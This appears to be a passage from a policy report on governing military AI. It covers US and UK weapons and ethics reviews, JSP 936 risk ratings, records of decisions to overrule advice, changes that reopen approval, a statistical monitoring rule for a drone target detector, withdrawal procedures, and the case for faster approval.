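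The United States has carried out legal reviews as a matter of policy since 1974 (Wood and Hamilton, *Winning by the Rules*, 2026). Britain has a treaty duty to carry them out under Article 36, which does not prescribe a method or require states to publish the result. The American reviews may be less secure than they look, because they rest on departmental policy and the Department of War's waiver board can set such policies aside. It is unclear whether that power extends to legal reviews, though the law of war would bind American forces either way.

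In Britain, the level of approval depends on the risk. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 has five risk ratings, which combine the likelihood and impact of ethical harm. Each defence organisation can approve its own minor and moderate cases. Major cases go to a committee covering all of defence. Severe and critical cases go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI that contributes to the use of force gets special attention.

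| Process | Who decides | How a project can avoid or overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy weapons safety board | The board, with officials accepting the remaining risk | A senior official accepts a risk that the board dislikes |
| Directive 3000.09 senior review | Two under secretaries and a senior general or admiral | The deputy secretary grants a waiver, or the weapon counts as semi-autonomous |
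| Legal weapons review | Government or military lawyers advise on whether the weapon is lawful | Nobody asks for a new review after a change |
| JSP 936 | Anyone from a local board to ministers | The project gives itself a lower risk rating |

For the British rating, projects estimate the risk that would remain if all safeguards were "in place and working as intended". A team that is too confident in its safeguards will therefore rate the risk too low and send its case to a less senior official. Someone outside the project should check the rating before anyone relies on it.

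Each British defence organisation also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board sends the ministry a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by evidence that auditors can check. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), these officers make sure suitable procedures exist but do not test or certify systems. In the first statements, every organisation identified a shortage of qualified staff as the greatest challenge. The published summary describes growing maturity but does not include the number of systems that reviews changed, delayed or stopped, so readers cannot tell how much the statements achieve.

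### Advice that a commander can overrule

The day before the fire, the Forrestal took on old bombs in poor condition. According to Gregory Freeman's book *Sailors to the End* (2002), the ship's ordnance crews warned that the bombs were dangerous, but the captain needed bombs for the next day's missions and no others were available. In the fire, the old bombs exploded much sooner than newer ones would have and killed many of the sailors fighting the flames.

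The captain may have been right to accept the bombs given what he knew, because a carrier without bombs cannot carry out its mission. But he could still have used the specialists' advice to keep the old bombs away from fuelled aircraft, or to warn the firefighters that they had less time than usual. Advisers who fail to stop a decision can still influence how it is carried out if they say what precautions to take should it go ahead.

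Whoever makes the decision also has to know that somebody may later ask for reasons. The Navy's system creates a record by requiring an official to sign for each remaining risk. The senior review of autonomous weapons probably creates one too, but the public can't see that record. An advisory body without a veto should therefore ask for a signature, a reason and an expiry date on every decision to overrule it.

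Pentagon officials already have to keep a record of this type, but only for delays. In a memo of 5 November 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told them to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The idea is a good one, because people seldom count the cost of saying no. But an official who has to explain every refusal and no approvals will tend to approve. Suppose the army has had time for only 996 of the truck's 3,588 stops. Its record of the decision could have both columns:

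| | If the army sends the truck now | If the army waits four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Likely harm | A late stop about once in 30 attempts, at worst | About four more drivers killed on crewed trucks |
| Basis for the estimate | 83 timed stops in each of 12 conditions | Losses over the past two months |
| Ways to reduce the harm | Nobody walks ahead of the truck | Fewer convoys, or an escort |
| Who accepts it | The brigade commander | The head of the test programme |

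### Changes that reopen approval

An approval covers a particular version of a system in particular conditions. For the drone's detector, the file should list in advance which changes make the approval lapse:

| Change | What could go wrong | Check before use resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model | It gets worse at something it used to do well | All the old tests, plus new ones for the intended improvement |
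| The drone gets a new camera or computer | The same scene produces different images or timing | Both versions film the same scenes side by side |
| The unit moves to another country | Buses, soil and light differ | Trials and new cut-offs based on local footage |
| The detector starts choosing targets instead of alerting an analyst | Old hazards become more serious and new ones appear | A new hazard analysis and a new approval |
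| The enemy changes its camouflage | Vehicles disappear from the alerts | Trials with the new camouflage |
| Errors rise above a set limit | Something has changed that nobody noticed | An investigation |

The Ministry of Defence makes several of these checks compulsory. After retraining, testers must test both old and new behaviour, because a network can lose old abilities as it learns new ones. An average score can hide this loss. Suppose the old detector finds 450 of 500 armoured vehicles in a test and the retrained one finds 455. But the retrained detector finds only 39 of the 60 vehicles under camouflage nets, down from 48, so its detection rate under nets has fallen from the required 80% to 65%.

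CSIS would repeat the full process only for material changes, such as a new network design or a new area of operations, and not for routine ones, such as retraining on fresh data from the same conditions. The distinction makes sense for deciding who has to approve a change, but it is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour will change. Wood and Hamilton note that even small changes to the data or training process can significantly alter a large model's behaviour. A routine update should therefore still have to pass every test the previous version passed.

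The army also has to know when a system has changed. In its June 2026 order on national security AI, the White House told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that discovers a dangerous fault therefore can't switch the system off without approval, so the contract should require the supplier to report such faults within hours.

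### A monitoring rule for the detector

Some changes are unannounced, so the army has to measure errors while a system is in use. Three of the ten officials GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would do this for their projects.

Suppose the detector missed 5% of armoured vehicles in its trials, and its limit is 10%. Each week, two people who do not work for the supplier look through stored frames from ten randomly chosen flight hours. That is 3,600 frames, or about ten hours of work at ten seconds each. With ten armoured vehicles an hour, they find about 100 and count how many the detector missed. The rule could be:

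*If the detector missed 10 or more of 100 vehicles, the unit shall warn its analysts and start an investigation. If it missed 13 or more, or 10 or more for two weeks running, the unit shall suspend it.*

A detector that still misses only 5% will sometimes have a bad week by chance. The binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of misses, shows how often:

| True miss rate | Chance of 10 or more misses in a week | Average time until suspension |
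|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | About 9 years |
| 10% | 55% | 3.5 weeks |
| 15% | 94% | 1.3 weeks |
| 20% | 99.8% | 1 week |

A healthy detector would therefore cause a false warning about three times in two years, which a unit can tolerate. False suspensions would be much rarer, but if 20 brigades each applied the rule separately, the army would suspend a healthy detector about twice a year. It could avoid most of these suspensions by first comparing results across brigades, since a software fault should appear in all of them.

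Suspending the detector after 10 misses in a single week would catch a 10% miss rate in less than two weeks on average, instead of three and a half. But each brigade would then have about three false suspensions every two years. How long the army can tolerate a faulty detector depends on how else it is monitoring the road.

The figures hold only if misses are unrelated. Ten vehicles filmed in the same fog may all go unnoticed, so false warnings will be more common than the table shows. Sampling a few minutes from each of many flights reduces this problem. The people checking the frames will also overlook some well-hidden vehicles, so the unit should compare their counts with reports from ground patrols.

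### Withdrawing the system

JSP 936 requires staff to take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and to do so "in a safe manner". For the detector, this involves more than switching off the software:

1. The officer on duty orders the suspension, without having to ask the project office.
2. Analysts go back to watching the video unaided, and the unit flies fewer missions if they can't cover them all.
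3. Technicians save the logs before anyone restarts or updates a drone.
4. They disable the model on every drone and compare fingerprints to make sure that no copy is still running.
5. Analysts recheck reports from the weeks before the suspension, and headquarters warns allies who use the same model.
6. The official who approved the detector decides whether it can return, after seeing the cause and the new test results.

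Returning to the previous version of the model is often quicker than repairing the new one, so the army should keep that version and its test results. But the previous version may perform just as badly if the cause of the problem is outside the software. For example, if the enemy has new camouflage, the older model won't recognise it either.

Withdrawal is realistic only if people can still do the work without the system. Analysts who have relied on alerts for a year may have become slower at searching video. One shift a month without the detector would keep them in practice and show the commander what the unit would lose during a suspension. Otherwise, the commander may keep a faulty detector because the unit has no workable alternative.

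### The case for moving faster

The objection to this review is that the delay can kill more people than the review saves. Wood and Hamilton write that forces in Ukraine adapt their software and equipment within days, while testing a retrained model can take longer than building the next one. A slow review then keeps an outdated model in use. Suppose new camouflage reduces the detector's success from 90% to 70%, and an update would restore it. For every 100 armoured vehicles that pass while the update waits for approval, the detector misses 20 more than it would with the update, and some of those will fire on soldiers.

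Officials seldom count the losses caused by delaying a good system. If a driverless truck runs over a soldier, an inquiry will examine the accident, but probably no inquiry will examine the deaths of drivers in crewed trucks that it could have replaced. Reviewers may lose their careers for approving a bad system but risk very little by delaying a good one, so they have a personal reason to ask for another test.

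Hegseth has made this view official policy. In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, reported by Eisner, he called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable and repeated his strategy's argument that moving too slowly is the greater danger. The Department of War wants the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. The unclassified strategy requires measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but not of errors after deployment.

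A small calculation shows where the argument is right. Suppose crewed convoys lose one driver a week, and the driverless truck has a one-in-five chance of a hidden defect that would kill 20 people before anyone found it. Two weeks of trials would reveal the defect three times out of four, and sixteen weeks would almost certainly do so.

| Trials before use | Drivers lost while waiting | Expected deaths from the defect | Total |
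|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 weeks | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 16 weeks | 16 | About 0 | 16 |

On these invented figures, the full trials are by far the worst choice, and Hegseth's criticism of them would be correct. A short trial is slightly better than none. If the chance of a defect is one in two, a short trial is much better than none, with 4.5 expected deaths instead of 10. In peacetime, when no drivers are dying, the full trials take only money and time. The best choice depends on the losses from waiting and the chance of a defect, and an army knows little about the chance of a defect until it has run some tests.

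The calculation also treats the length of a trial as fixed. The truck's longest test plan, 7,536 stops, takes 16 weeks at 40 hours a week, but a track that runs day and night could finish it in 26 days. More tracks, staff and instruments would reduce the delay without weakening the evidence, although the Pentagon cut its central testing office in 2025.

### Approving changes faster

A project can agree with the approving official beforehand on which changes may go ahead and how testers will check them. For the detector, such a plan might read:

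*The supplier may retrain the detector once a month on footage from the approved region. The new version may enter service within five days if it meets every limit in the specification on footage that the supplier has not seen. A new camera, region, role or network design needs full approval.*

Suppliers are limited to one attempt a month because repeated attempts make it more likely that a poor version will pass by luck. If each poor version has a 5% chance of passing, a supplier who submits 12 has a 46% chance that at least one gets through. Testers also need to replace some of their private footage regularly, because a supplier can work out what it contains from repeated results.

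CSIS recommends a similar fast route for Britain. Contracts would specify in advance which signs call for retraining, such as falling performance or reports from operators, and who decides. These are proposals, with no results yet. American medical regulators have more experience. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration has had explicit authority from Congress to approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes together with the device, so planned updates do not need a new application. But a military plan would need to expire sooner because adversaries, unlike patients, disguise themselves to defeat the software.

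Projects can also reuse evidence. Kapusta and colleagues want teams to fit existing safety, security and ethics documents into the assurance case instead of repeating the tests. If the truck gets a new radio, for example, the team can keep the results of the brake trials and repeat only the trials that involve the radio link. Teams can reuse results only if the records show exactly what the testers tried.

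New Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", in force since 8 September 2026, should help with such records. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the guidance encourages software reuse across the department. Teams must record the AI models, versions and important datasets they used to write or test software. They must also treat AI-written code as "unverified input", and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams check that performance benchmarks are sufficient before deployment and monitor them continuously afterwards. The department issued these rules in the same year as its call to eliminate blockers, so its software officials evidently think that some checks are compatible with speed. After three months, it is too early to tell whether teams follow the rules.

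Wood and Hamilton suggest starting the review earlier by placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies. The companies could consult them when they wished, and engineers could correct problems before building on them, which could save a great deal of rework. But advisers who helped shape a weapon would find it hard to judge it impartially, and QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that an adviser's formal independence is not enough. The advisers in the company and the reviewers who recommend approval should be different people.

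The effect of faster buying is also uncertain. In April 2026 Britain opened a procurement route that aims to award contracts for software, AI and off-the-shelf equipment in three months. According to CSIS, the Ministry of Defence had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million. The comparison overstates the improvement, because the old average includes ships and aircraft and the three months is only a target. Both figures also measure the time to award a contract, not the time until a unit has a working system.

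Some evidence suggests that clear rules can speed up adoption. The UK Ministry of Defence reports that JSP 936 gave project teams more confidence to proceed and helped suppliers understand what the ministry wanted. This is the ministry's opinion of its own policy, and it published no figures on time saved. It could collect them fairly easily by recording the dates of each AI system's contract, approval and first use. It could also record the number of serious faults in the first year.
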